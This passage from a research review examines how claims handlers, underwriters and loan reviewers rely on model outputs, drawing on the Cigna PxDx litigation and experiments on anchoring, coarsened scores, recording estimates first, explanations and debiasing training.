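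Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says its doctors review the treatment, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also argues that the process speeds up payment of valid claims, and that its doctors would reverse a denial if an appeal showed the treatment was necessary. In a statement that Hilton quotes, Cigna says PxDx does not use AI or an algorithm and applies only after patients have received treatment.

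In March 2025, the judge dismissed some legal claims but let others proceed, including one for breach of fiduciary duty. Cigna's plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and the judge rejected the company's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He ruled only on whether the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue, and did not establish how long doctors spent on each insurance claim.

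A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one plaintiff, leaving two. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the judge to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to file their request to represent a wider class. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A similar case against the company is under way in Connecticut.

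If Cigna's doctors did spend 1.2 seconds per claim, anchoring is a poor description of what happened. Anchoring distorts a judgement, and a doctor who approves a batch without opening the files has not judged the claims. If Cigna is right that the doctors were checking claims against a written policy, they would often agree with the system because both were applying the same rule.

### Agreement under targets and time pressure

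Suppose a program predicts that a patient will need 18 days of care. Three reviewers who would each have estimated 24 days without the program recommend stopping at 18. The first now believes that 18 days is enough, although the program isn't accurate enough to justify such a large change. The second still believes the patient needs 24 days, but has a target to meet. The third has 80 files to finish by the evening and hasn't read the notes. Only the first reviewer is anchored, but the insurer's records look the same for all three.

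The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the prediction until reviewers had recorded their own estimates might help those who anchor on it, but reviewers who follow the program to meet a target would still have to meet that target. To measure the target's effect, an insurer could drop it for a randomly chosen group of reviewers and still show them the prediction. If that group agreed with the program less often than the other reviewers did, the target was responsible for the difference. The documents on pay and performance in the UnitedHealth case might show what the company rewarded, but not what reviewers believed about each patient.

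Targets can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the model predicts an 18-day stay for a patient who needs 24 days. If the insurer stops paying after 18 days and the patient goes home, the records show an 18-day stay and the prediction looks perfect. If the insurer later trains the model on those records, it will learn to predict short stays for similar patients.

### What adjusters say about AI tools

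The job-review site Glassdoor found that 98% of claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative, the highest rate of any occupation it examined, according to TechSpot. Ahmad Jackson, who worked in claims at a large insurer, told *Wired* that its AI often misclassified new claims, which adjusters then had to send to the right department. He said they also had to deal with faulty summaries. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster, warned that a summary that leaves out an important detail from a medical report can lead to a wrong payout.

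The 98% figure covers only reviews that mention AI, so it could arise even if most adjusters were content with their AI tools. Suppose 300 of 1,000 adjusters dislike their tools and 700 are content. If 50 of the first group and one of the second mention AI in a review, 98% of those reviews will be negative. Adjusters may also criticize AI because they fear for their jobs. Employment in the occupation fell by 21% between May 2025 and May 2026, and Glassdoor's senior economist says that criticism of AI often rises when workers have such fears.

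These accounts are more useful as a list of things that go wrong. An adjuster who starts from an AI summary may never open the page with the missing detail, which would be biased search. But adjusters can complain only about errors they notice, and anchoring and automation bias do most harm when nobody notices the error. The complaints also can't show whether adjusters trust the tools too little, because Jackson's low opinion of his employer's system may have been accurate.

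### The study that would fill the gap

In the missing study, claims handlers would give their own estimates before seeing a model's output, using cases with known outcomes. Water claims would be suitable. For each claim, handlers would estimate the probability that the leak was slow, and therefore excluded from the policy, and decide whether to pay.

Finding known outcomes would be the hardest part. Insurers usually investigate suspicious claims and simply pay the others, so they learn little about the claims that looked honest. An insurer would have to send an engineer to inspect a random sample of leaks, whatever their fraud scores, and keep the findings out of the test files. (Underwriting would be harder still. A policy with expected claims of €10,000 a year may have none for several years, so researchers would need to compare prices with the average cost of many similar policies.)

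The researchers would randomly assign handlers to four groups:

| Group | Procedure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own estimate, then model output, then final estimate | Measures the weight on the model |
| 2 | Own estimate, then a second look at the file without the output, then final estimate | Shows how much estimates change anyway |
| 3 | Model output and file together, then final estimate | Shows whether recording an own estimate first makes a difference |
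| 4 | Same as group 1, with a bonus for staying close to the model | Measures the effect of a target |

The second group would fill the main gap in the pathology experiment, where nobody judged the images twice without the AI. All handlers should learn how accurate the model is on referred claims, so that the researchers can calculate how much weight its output deserves. The output for each claim could come from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random, as in the university admissions study. This would show the output's influence without deceiving anyone. The researchers could also study explanations by revealing the prediction first and the explanation afterwards, and asking for a new estimate each time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses this kind of staged design to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation.

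*Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers two useful measures for decisions to pay or refuse, based on cases where a person's first decision differs from the AI's. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person rejects. Suppose a handler and the model disagree on 100 claims, and the model is right on 60. The handler switches on 45 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 40. Despite over-reliance of 50% and under-reliance of 25%, the handler ends up right on 65 of the 100 claims, compared with 40 by ignoring the model and 60 by always following it. The researchers should therefore also report the final accuracy.

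A version for underwriters would need to allow for the disagreement that the noise audits found. With a standard deviation of 58%, the average prices of two groups of 50 underwriters would typically differ by about 12% on any one case by chance, enough to hide a 10% anchoring effect. Each underwriter should therefore price many cases, seeing the higher of the two models' prices on some and the lower on others, so that the researchers can compare the same underwriter's pricing under both conditions.

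## Tests of decision-support design

A lender or insurer can change how strongly a model's output influences its reviewers without changing the model. It can show the output in less detail, withhold it until the reviewer has made an estimate, make the reviewer stop and think, ask for more than a single number, or explain the output differently. A design that makes reviewers rely less on a model improves decisions only if they relied on it too much before, so it can help one team and harm another.

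### Replacing the score with a yes or a no

Lenders already use coarsening, which replaces a fine-grained score with a few categories. The German traffic light has three colours, and the automated systems of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, argue that such categories improve decisions only if the cut-off between them is in the right place.

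Discarding information can help a reviewer who gives the model too little weight. Suppose a lender should approve anyone who is more likely than not to repay, and the model has already used everything the reviewer can see. The model puts one applicant's chance of repaying at 55% and another's at 95%, so the reviewer should approve both, but the reviewer gives the model a weight of only 0.5.

| Reviewer's own estimate for both applicants | Final estimate if the model shows 55% | Final estimate if the model shows 95% | Final estimate if the model shows only "above 50%" |
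|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47.5%: decline | 67.5%: approve | 57.5%: approve both |
| 20% | 37.5%: decline | 57.5%: approve | 47.5%: decline both |

In the last column, the reviewer can't tell the applicants apart and treats each as having the average score of 75%. If the reviewer's own estimate is 40%, the applicant who scored 55% now gets the loan. If it is 20%, the stronger applicant is now refused. Coarsening therefore helps overall only if it leads to more good decisions than it prevents. That depends on how often reviewers disagree with the model mildly and how often they disagree strongly.

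In Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory, the recommended cut-off is the point at which someone who knew only the model's score would switch from declining to approving. This rule is an approximation that works well if moving the cut-off slightly would hardly change how often reviewers follow the signal, and if the cases in which they follow it resemble the rest.

They tested the theory in October and November 2024 on 149 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real applications to the lender Home Credit, after ten for practice. An application showed the size of the loan, the repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three credit scores. Participants knew what share of applicants repaid on time, how well the model performed, and that it had used all the details on their screen. They earned ten cents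 for each correct approval or refusal, so the right cut-off for approval was a 50% chance of repayment.

Everyone judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order:

| What participants saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The model's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
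| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The signal at 50% outperformed the raw probability by 4 percentage points and the condition without AI by 6. The 4-point advantage has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 7.3 points, and it shrinks to 2.9 points when the analysis compares decisions on the same applications. Participants also took about 7% less time per application with the signal than with the probability, or 42.6 seconds on average.

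The signals at 30% and 70% did no better than showing nothing. Participants interpreted them sensibly, approving more applicants after a "yes" at 70% than after a "yes" at 30%. But both signals put an applicant with a 35% chance of repaying in the same category as one with a 65% chance, so participants could not tell the two apart from the signal. A lender that copied the successful 50% cut-off could make the same mistake. The lender in the severance example breaks even at a 10% risk of default, so its cut-off should be a 90% chance of repayment.

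The improvement came mainly from fewer wrongful declines, especially when a participant's own estimate was between 34% and 66%. Participants had given their own reading of the application too much weight, even though they knew that the model had used the same facts. Always following the model would have produced 82% correct decisions, so even with the best signal, participants recovered only about a third of the accuracy they had lost by departing from the model's probability.

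That benchmark also shows how much this experiment differs from a difficult referral. The participants had no information that the model lacked, so departing from its advice was on average a mistake. In the severance loan, the reviewer does have such information, in the pension letter. Suppose the letter halves the odds of default. A reviewer who sees the model's estimate of 14% should lower it to 7.5% and approve. If the screen shows only "above 10%", the reviewer can't tell how close the couple were to approval. With an average risk of 25% in that category, the same letter lowers the estimate to about 14%, and the reviewer should decline.

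Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people do have private information. They also report a conflicting result by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), who found no benefit from coarsening when online participants checked facts. That experiment used a different task, different participants and a different form of signal (the average score within each category), so it is unclear which difference mattered.

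When participants could choose, 69 chose the probability, 45 a yes/no signal and 35 no AI. Half of those who had earned most with a yes/no signal chose the probability. However, ten decisions per condition are too few to show which format suits a person, because luck alone would typically move a score by about 14 percentage points.

### Recording an own estimate first

A reviewer who writes down an estimate before seeing the model's output can't base it on that output, so the two estimates' errors should be more independent. Suppose a reviewer and a model are each typically wrong by 10 points and the reviewer averages their estimates. The average is typically wrong by 8.7 points if seeing the model's output first creates a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, and by 7.1 points if the errors are independent.

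Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this with 732 online workers. Each worker saw the details of 40 loans from the online lender Lending Club and estimated the risk of default in steps of ten percentage points. One group worked alone, another saw the model's prediction with each loan, and another made an initial estimate before seeing the prediction and a final one after. Each estimate's score was 1 minus its squared error, so a perfect forecast scored 1 and a constant answer of 50% scored 0.75.

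People working alone scored 0.757. Those who saw the model's prediction scored 0.802, those who gave their own estimate before seeing it scored 0.813, and the model scored 0.823. The advantage of giving an estimate first was statistically significant (p = 0.019) but small. Since 26% of the loans defaulted, someone who put the risk of default at 30% for every loan would have scored about 0.806, more than the group that only saw the prediction.

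Participants who recorded an estimate before seeing the model's prediction scored 0.799 on those initial estimates, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the model. Green and Chen suggest that seeing the model's predictions on earlier loans had taught participants how to judge later ones. Most of the group's advantage over people working alone therefore came from learning across loans, and only a little from combining their own estimate with the model's on each loan.

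The experiment also does not show that recording an estimate cures excessive deference, because its participants, like Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists, relied too little on model predictions. The model had used every fact in the loan descriptions, and groups that copied its prediction more often tended to score better.

A parallel task, in which 1,156 workers judged whether defendants would miss court or face another arrest before trial, produced a similar ranking. Relative to the model's predictions, people who simply saw those predictions rated black defendants as riskier than white ones by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points among those who recorded an estimate first. The lending task could not test for racial bias because the loan data did not include race.

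Participants in every group judged accuracy poorly. More confident participants were no more accurate, and in the lending task, among those who recorded their estimates first, they were slightly less accurate. Participants also failed to recognise when their set of 40 predictions was better or worse than usual. This was very hard to detect, because the sets differed only by chance and most participants never learned any outcomes.

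Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a clearer drawback to having specialists record an opinion first. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays, seeing an AI's findings either from the start or only after recording a provisional opinion. Recording an opinion first did not slow them down, but it made them less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, and they rated its advice as less useful.

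A reviewer can evidently anchor on their own provisional opinion instead of the model's. Whether this does harm depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose recording an estimate lowers the weight a reviewer gives the model from 0.8 to 0.5. If reviewer and model are both typically wrong by 10 points and their errors are independent, the final error falls from 8.2 to 7.1 points. If the model is typically wrong by only 5 points and the reviewer still by 10, the final error rises from 4.5 to 5.6 points.

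The coarsening experiment includes a newer test with lending staff. In a random tenth of the cases, participants saw the model's output before the application. In another random tenth, they gave a final estimate without first recording an initial one. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that neither change systematically affected decisions or final estimates. This counts against a large anchoring effect, but a tenth of the decisions made with AI is only about 600, too few to reliably detect a difference of two or three points in accuracy. Participants nearly always had to record an initial estimate, so they may have formed one out of habit even when not asked. The whole application also fitted on a single page, so the model's output could hardly have kept them from reading further.

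### Pre-filled answers and immediate feedback

Green and Chen tested two other changes to the screen. In one, the answer form already contained the model's prediction, which participants could change, much like the slider that started at the recommended credit line in Costello and colleagues' experiment. Pre-filling the form made no significant difference to accuracy compared with showing the prediction beside an empty form. This is some reassurance about pre-filled fields, but the experiment couldn't show whether they lead people to overlook contrary evidence, because participants had none.

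Another group learned after each loan whether the borrower had defaulted. Their score fell to 0.779, below that of people who saw only the predictions. After the first result, they began to answer 0% or 100% much more often, as though their task were to guess the outcome. Such answers lower the expected score. For a loan with a 20% risk of default, the expected score is 0.84 for an answer of 20% and 0.80 for an answer of 0%. A credit department that shows reviewers individual defaults could encourage the same habit, so reporting outcomes for groups of similar loans would be safer.

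### Prompts that force reflection

Some designs make the reviewer take an extra step before accepting an output. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these with 199 online participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Depending on their group, participants had to click to see the AI's suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait for the suggestion to appear. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation.

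Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a prompt may be least effective for the reviewers who need it most. A lender would also have to test how often the prompt makes people reject good advice.

The effect of a prompt also depends on when reviewers see it. A prompt that appears only on an override would probably discourage good and bad overrides alike, as having to type a correction did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. A question that every reviewer must answer before seeing the recommendation favours neither decision. For the severance loan, the form could ask which documents show how the couple will pay the instalments during the next ten months. This would direct the reviewer to the pension letter, unlike a general instruction to "consider carefully".

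Extra time alone is a weaker remedy, because it helped little in the earlier time-limit experiments when a model's mistakes were hard to see. A 30-second pause on each of 80 files would also take 40 minutes of a handler's day.

### Asking for a distribution

An insurer could ask for a range of possible values instead of a single number. *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this weakens anchoring in a preregistered experiment with 732 participants. Participants were first asked whether the average hotel room in Rome had cost more or less than either $134 or $546. They then estimated past prices by giving either a single average or a full distribution showing how common they thought different prices were.

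The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was 2.4 times larger when people gave a single average than when they gave a distribution, so asking for a distribution removed nearly 60% of the effect. If the same ratio applied to insurance claims, and a high and a low figure in the file normally made handlers' repair estimates differ by €1,200, asking for a distribution would reduce the difference to €500.

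On the water claim, a handler might judge that out of ten similar repairs, two would cost about €4,000, four about €6,000 and four about €8,000. The form could calculate the average, €6,400, so the handler would never have to choose a single figure close to the model's €5,200.

Participants' distributions still leaned towards the anchor, and both anchors made the distributions narrower than those of people who had seen no anchor. A handler who had seen a proposed payment might therefore misjudge the cost and also be too sure of the estimate. An insurer that used the width of the distribution to choose claims for a second opinion would then miss some of those that most needed one.

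Holm and colleagues offer two reasons why distributions might reduce anchoring. Producing a distribution takes more mental effort, which may leave less capacity for starting at the anchor and adjusting from it. A distribution also resembles a single-number anchor less than a point estimate does, and anchors tend to have more influence when they resemble the required answer. If similarity is the main reason, the benefit could shrink when the model also shows a range.

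The experiment did not involve a model, and the suggested hotel prices were not advice. A good pricing model's output deserves weight, so a form that weakens its influence could make estimates worse. The method also takes time, because participants first had to learn what averages, distributions and histograms were and pass a test on them. It seems better suited to estimating repair costs and premiums than to predicting a single borrower's default, which will either happen or not.

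### Explanations that help with one error and hide another

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake, but the best explanation depends on the kind of mistake. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. The 8,860 participants were ordinary adults, not reviewers, and imagined they were applying for credit. Each saw five applications, each with the algorithm's decision and an explanation, and earned money for correctly accepting or challenging the decisions.

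Two of the decisions were right and three were wrongful rejections. In one, the algorithm's data included a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it relied entirely on debt-collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it ignored other important facts, including an income of £280,000.

One group's explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. Another group saw only the factors the algorithm had used, with the importance and direction of each. Other groups saw these factors with the sources and averages, and some also saw the exact decision rule. More than 90% of participants in every group judged the two correct decisions correctly. The table shows how many successfully challenged the wrong ones.

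| Error | All available data | Factors used | Factors with sources and averages | The same, plus the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Failure to consider relevant factors | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

The full list of data made the wrong input slightly harder to spot but flawed logic much easier to challenge. Belton and colleagues suggest that a longer list hides a simple mistake among other entries, and that explaining the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether it followed its rule rather than whether the rule makes sense. That would be a form of biased reading, because the explanation would determine what people look for in the evidence.

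A simpler possibility is that participants who saw the full list challenged the decision because the list pointed to the strongest argument against it. The full list compared the applicant's income with that of past applicants, even where the algorithm had ignored income, while the other explanations left out anything the algorithm had not used. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. It also used only one application for each type of error, so some of the differences may be specific to those applications.

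The overall result also depends on the mix of errors. Across the five applications, the full list produced the highest share of correct judgements, 82%, because two of the three errors involved flawed logic. With the full list, participants detected wrong inputs 2 percentage points less often than with the list of factors used, but detected flawed logic an average of 8.5 points more often. The full list would therefore lose its advantage if wrong inputs were more than about four times as common as flawed logic. Files sent to a reviewer because a form could not record the facts, like the severance loan, may contain many wrong inputs.

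Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any explanation works better than a decision shown without one. Green and Chen made that comparison in 2019. Listing the factors that had pushed the model's prediction up or down did not significantly improve accuracy. In the lending task, this was the only design with which people relied more on the model's better predictions, but in the pretrial task they relied more on its worse ones. The microlending experiment described earlier had a more favourable result.

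### What staff prefer and what helps them

In *Designing effective explainable AI*, Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2026) asked people in the Netherlands who already work with AI-supported decisions to rate different ways of presenting an explanation. The study covered business credit and suspected fraud in car-insurance claims. The explanations included charts of the most important factors, comparisons with similar cases, decision rules, and counterfactuals, which show what would have to differ for the result to change.

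The staff preferred short, visual explanations, such as a few decision rules or a chart comparing the case's risk with that of similar cases. Compliance officers, consultants and developers often favoured more complete and technical versions. These differences are plausible, since a claims handler needs to decide individual cases and a compliance officer may need to defend the whole system. But the sample was small, and ratings of usefulness or clarity don't measure whether an explanation improves decisions.

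The British experiment gives a reason to doubt them. A few decision rules were among the staff's favourites, but in the experiment, adding the decision rule made participants 12 percentage points less likely to challenge the algorithm's reliance on a single factor. People who saw the factors or the rule were also more confident that they could challenge wrong decisions (76% to 78%, against 72% with the full list of data), but they were worse at it. The participants were consumers, and credit officers may know from experience when a rule is too crude. A lender would need to test its own staff with files that contain known errors.

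Preferences still matter, because reviewers may ignore or work around a design they dislike. The results from Maathuis and colleagues could guide the choice between designs that perform equally well. A short explanation can also be useful, for example by naming the one important fact that the model did not use.

### Which design suits which fault

A yes/no signal best suits reviewers who give a model too little weight and rarely have information it lacks. If they never have such information, letting the model decide would be even more accurate, as the 82% benchmark shows. A lender that is legally required to have a person in the process could show the yes/no signal when the reviewer has no extra information, and the full probability when a file contains unusual documents.

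Recording their own estimate before seeing the model's is a better choice for reviewers who give a model too much weight, especially if they have independent information. The veterinary radiologists' lower agreement with the AI suggests that recording an estimate first can reduce deference. Forced reflection reduced acceptance of wrong advice in the ingredient task. Both designs would make matters worse for a team that already resists an accurate model. For repair costs and prices, a distribution is another option.

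In theory, coarsening can also curb excessive trust in the model. Suppose that, given a reviewer's reading of a file, approval is right only when the model's score is above 60, but the reviewer trusts the model too much and approves from 50. A yes-or-no signal with its cut-off at 60 gives an applicant who scored 55 a "no", and the reviewer correctly declines. But the right cut-off depends on the reviewer's reading of each file, so the system would have to collect that reading before choosing the signal. Dreyfuss and Hoong consider it impractical to do this for every case.

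Some reviewers follow a model because an error looks worse when they have overridden a recommendation. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) showed in a theoretical model that withholding recommendations in uncertain cases can improve decisions when reviewers behave this way. Unlike an output such as "14%: decline", the yellow light in the German banks gives the risk analyst no recommendation to override.

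These experiments give only indirect evidence on selective reading, because none recorded which documents people opened. A list of all available data is the most promising type of explanation, since it can draw attention to facts that the model ignored. Software that compares each input with the documents and flags mismatches could offset the list's weakness with wrong inputs. Presenting arguments for both answers, as in the experiment with GPT-3.5, has a similar purpose. Hiding the fraud score until the handler has recorded what the documents show, as suggested earlier for the water claim, would protect both the handler's reading of each document and the final estimate from bias.

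Most teams will include people with opposite faults. Dreyfuss and Hoong used their participants' past decisions to predict which signal would suit each of them. They would keep 55% of participants on the 50% cut-off, move 30% to the 70% cut-off and move 15% to the 30% cut-off. They predict a further gain of 2.5 percentage points, but that figure comes from simulated decisions and still needs a live test. With personal signals, two reviewers could also see different messages about the same applicant, which a lender might find hard to explain to a customer who asks how it decided.

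## Tests of training and instructions

A reviewer who has learned to avoid a bias could in principle do so on every file, whereas a new screen layout helps only with the system it belongs to. "Training" can mean warning reviewers that they may be biased, teaching them a procedure for examining a file, giving them practice with feedback, or telling them where a particular model goes wrong. These approaches need separate evidence, because people can know about a bias without knowing how to correct it.

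### Warnings and self-awareness

The AI Act relies partly on overseers' awareness that they may trust a system too much, but older experiments give little reason to expect awareness alone to help much. In the COMPAS experiment described earlier, a written warning made no significant difference. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people with firm views on the death penalty to assess two studies that had reached opposite conclusions about whether it deters murder. Participants told to be as objective as possible still thought better of the study that supported their own view.

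Results from a recent hiring experiment seemed more hopeful. A University of Washington press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test meant to detect subconscious bias. The original paper, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), supports a much narrower claim.

The 528 online participants each worked on four vacancies, with four minutes per vacancy to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four had equally strong résumés, while the fifth was plainly unqualified. In the most biased condition, a simulated AI recommended both White candidates for well-paid jobs and neither for low-paid ones, or the reverse. Participants then favoured the AI's preferred group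 about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs and about 85% for low-paid ones. With no AI or a balanced one, they showed no significant preference.

The four candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in a single set of résumés showed the AI's recommendation to be wrong, and following it was not automation bias in the strict sense. The discrimination appeared only across many decisions. Loan reviewers could face the same problem, since each decline may look defensible on its own even if the model treats one group worse. The lender would have to look for the pattern in its decisions as a whole.

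The exercise that supposedly reduced bias was an implicit association test, which some participants took before choosing candidates and others took afterwards. It lasts about five minutes and measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when a racial group is paired with high or low status. The 13% is how much more often people chose candidates who contradicted the racial stereotype for the job when they took the test first. For example, the preference for Black candidates in well-paid jobs rose by 13.0%.

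That figure doesn't measure how far people followed the AI. Some participants saw an AI that favoured candidates who went against the stereotype, so when they chose more of those candidates, they were agreeing with the AI more. The effect of the task order differed significantly between well-paid and badly paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test may also have revealed to participants that the study was about race, which the researchers had tried to hide.

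The AI also influenced participants who later rated its recommendations as poor. They were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-White candidates.

### Considering the opposite

Lord and colleagues told another group to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. This largely corrected the bias, which the general appeal to objectivity had not done.

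Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, applied the same idea to anchoring. They asked people in the car trade to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. The suggestion had less influence on those who first had to give reasons against it. This result fits the selective-retrieval account of anchoring.

For the severance loan, a reviewer could proceed as follows:

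1. Write down the current leaning, which is to decline because the model puts the risk at 14%.
2. Assume that the couple will repay, and list what the file should then contain. They would need enough money for the next ten months and an income after that.
3. Look for those facts. The bank statement shows €45,000, and the letter confirms the pension.
4. Reconsider any evidence dismissed earlier. A reviewer who ignored the front-desk note as a colleague's opinion should ask whether an unfavourable note from the same colleague would have counted.
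5. Make a new estimate of the risk, and then decide.

The procedure should challenge the reviewer's leaning, whether it is to approve or to decline. A reviewer who wants to approve the loan should assume that the couple will default and look for the cause, such as another debt that the €45,000 has to cover. If reviewers argued only against the model, they would move away from it even when it was right. Resisting the suggested car price was an improvement because that price deserved little weight, but an accurate score deserves more.

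### Practice with feedback

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two forms of training in research funded by an American intelligence agency. Participants either watched a video for about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. One experiment covered confirmation bias and two other biases, and a second covered anchoring and two more. The videos explained the biases and ways to counter them. The games also led players into biased decisions and gave them practice problems and feedback on how biased they had been.

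Morewedge and colleagues tested participants before the training, immediately afterwards, and again eight or 12 weeks later.

| Training | Reduction in bias immediately afterwards | Reduction after eight or 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Game | At least 32% | At least 24% |
| Video | At least 19% | At least 19% |

Participants also improved on types of problem the training had not covered. But reducing a bias by a quarter may not change a decision. Suppose the right estimate for the couple's risk of default is 8%, and anchoring raises it to 11%. Cutting that excess by 24% brings the estimate down to 10.3%, still above the lender's break-even point of 10%, so the reviewer still declines. If anchoring had raised the estimate only to 10.5%, the same cut would bring it down to 9.9%, and the reviewer would approve. Both calculations assume that an improvement on test problems carries over fully to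 loan files.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the game on confirmation bias affected a decision that participants had no reason to connect with the game. The participants were 290 graduate students at the business school HEC Paris, who had signed up for the game on different dates. In an ordinary class, the students analysed a case about whether a motor-racing team should enter a race in cold weather.

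One graph in the case showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures at races without a failure. Only someone who compared the two could see that an engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. A credit officer who remembers the restaurants that defaulted but not the ones that repaid makes a similar mistake to someone who looks only at the graph of failures.

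Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not, a relative reduction of about 19%. Racing was the worse decision, so most of the trained students still chose badly. (One copy of the paper gives the reduction as 29% in its abstract, but the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the journal's website gives 19%, which matches the two shares.) Trained students were also less confident in their choice and wrote fewer arguments in favour of racing, the latter according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*.

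The students chose their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Trained students scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, for example, although the training itself might have caused that. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades, and the effect remained. It also appeared among students who played the game within three days before or after the case, which makes differing motivation a less likely explanation.

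How long the effect lasted is less clear. The Association for Psychological Science describes it as equally strong in students who had trained recently and those who had trained at least 43 days earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups, but the shares hint that much of the benefit faded within days:

| When students played the game | Share who chose to race |
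|---|---|
| Up to three days before the case | 48% |
| Four to 11 days before (calculated from the published shares) | 63% |
| 43 to 52 days before | 63% |
| Not before the case | 72% |

With groups this small, the nine-point gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The apparent fading could also be due to chance, or to differences between classes, since students in different classes took the case on different dates.

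### Does such training transfer?

The more pessimistic view is that training improves judgement only when it is extensive, and even then mostly within the subject taught. People may learn to correct a bias when a test reminds them of it but fail to notice it at work. Morewedge and colleagues cite weather forecasters, who estimate the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge, and doctors, whose choice between treatments can change when the same outcomes are described as deaths instead of survivors. But they also report that university statistics courses help people reason about everyday problems. Such courses take far longer than an hour, so they fit the view that training has to be extensive.

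Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024), in *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all*, acknowledge that most evidence since 1972 had supported pessimism about such training. Their experiment is a counterexample, because the racing case differed from the game in subject and format and included no reminder of bias. However, they tested one case in one school, and the "field" setting was a classroom exercise with no money at stake. Morewedge and Scopelliti worked on both studies, and the game is proprietary, which makes the work harder for other researchers to repeat.

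Sellier and colleagues mention the concern that training could interfere with generally useful rules of thumb. For reviewers who use a model, trusting an accurate score is one such rule, and a course on anchoring might teach them to resist every number they see first. Neither study tested whether trained people also rejected good advice.

### Learning from experienced underwriters

Employers can avoid the problem of transfer by training people on the kinds of cases they decide at work. Maistry (2019), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of a Training Programme*, did this with insurance underwriters in Singapore. He first asked 30 underwriters at an international reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, to think aloud about whether to accept risks. From their answers he drew ten simple rules for what makes a risk insurable.

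In one case, an insurer considers covering the cost of a divorce. A trainee accepted the risk because good statistics on divorce exist. A chief underwriter declined it because customers can influence whether they divorce, and an insured event should be random. In another case, less experienced underwriters refused to cover farmers' losses because of recent droughts, while the chief underwriter accepted but proposed limiting payouts and spreading the risk across countries.

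The experiment involved 109 professionals and 111 people without underwriting experience, nearly all students. All participants decided whether to accept or decline 20 risks, and later judged 20 new ones. Between the tests, the training group spent about an hour comparing their answers with the reasoning of junior and senior underwriters and learning the rules behind that reasoning. The control group instead watched a talk by Daniel Kahneman on expertise and bias.

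| Group | Score out of 10 after the training | Score out of 10 after the talk |
|---|---|---|
| All professionals | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Underwriters with one to four years' experience | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Underwriters with ten or more years' experience | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| People without underwriting experience | 6.6 | 5.6 |

These scores are adjusted for differences in first-test scores. The difference for the most experienced underwriters was not statistically significant. Before the training, all participants together averaged 5.7, compared with about 5 for guessing. The control group's score rose from 5.6 to 5.9, which could be chance, so an hour of general training on bias seems to have done little to improve underwriting accuracy.

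The large gain may partly show that participants learned what Maistry considered the right answer. He was a senior underwriter who chose the cases, identified the rules, taught the course and tested people on the same rules straight afterwards. The scores did not depend on whether real policies made or lost money. Most participants were not randomly assigned. The professionals in the control group had picked a session by date, without knowing what it contained, and a coin toss decided which of two student classes received the training.

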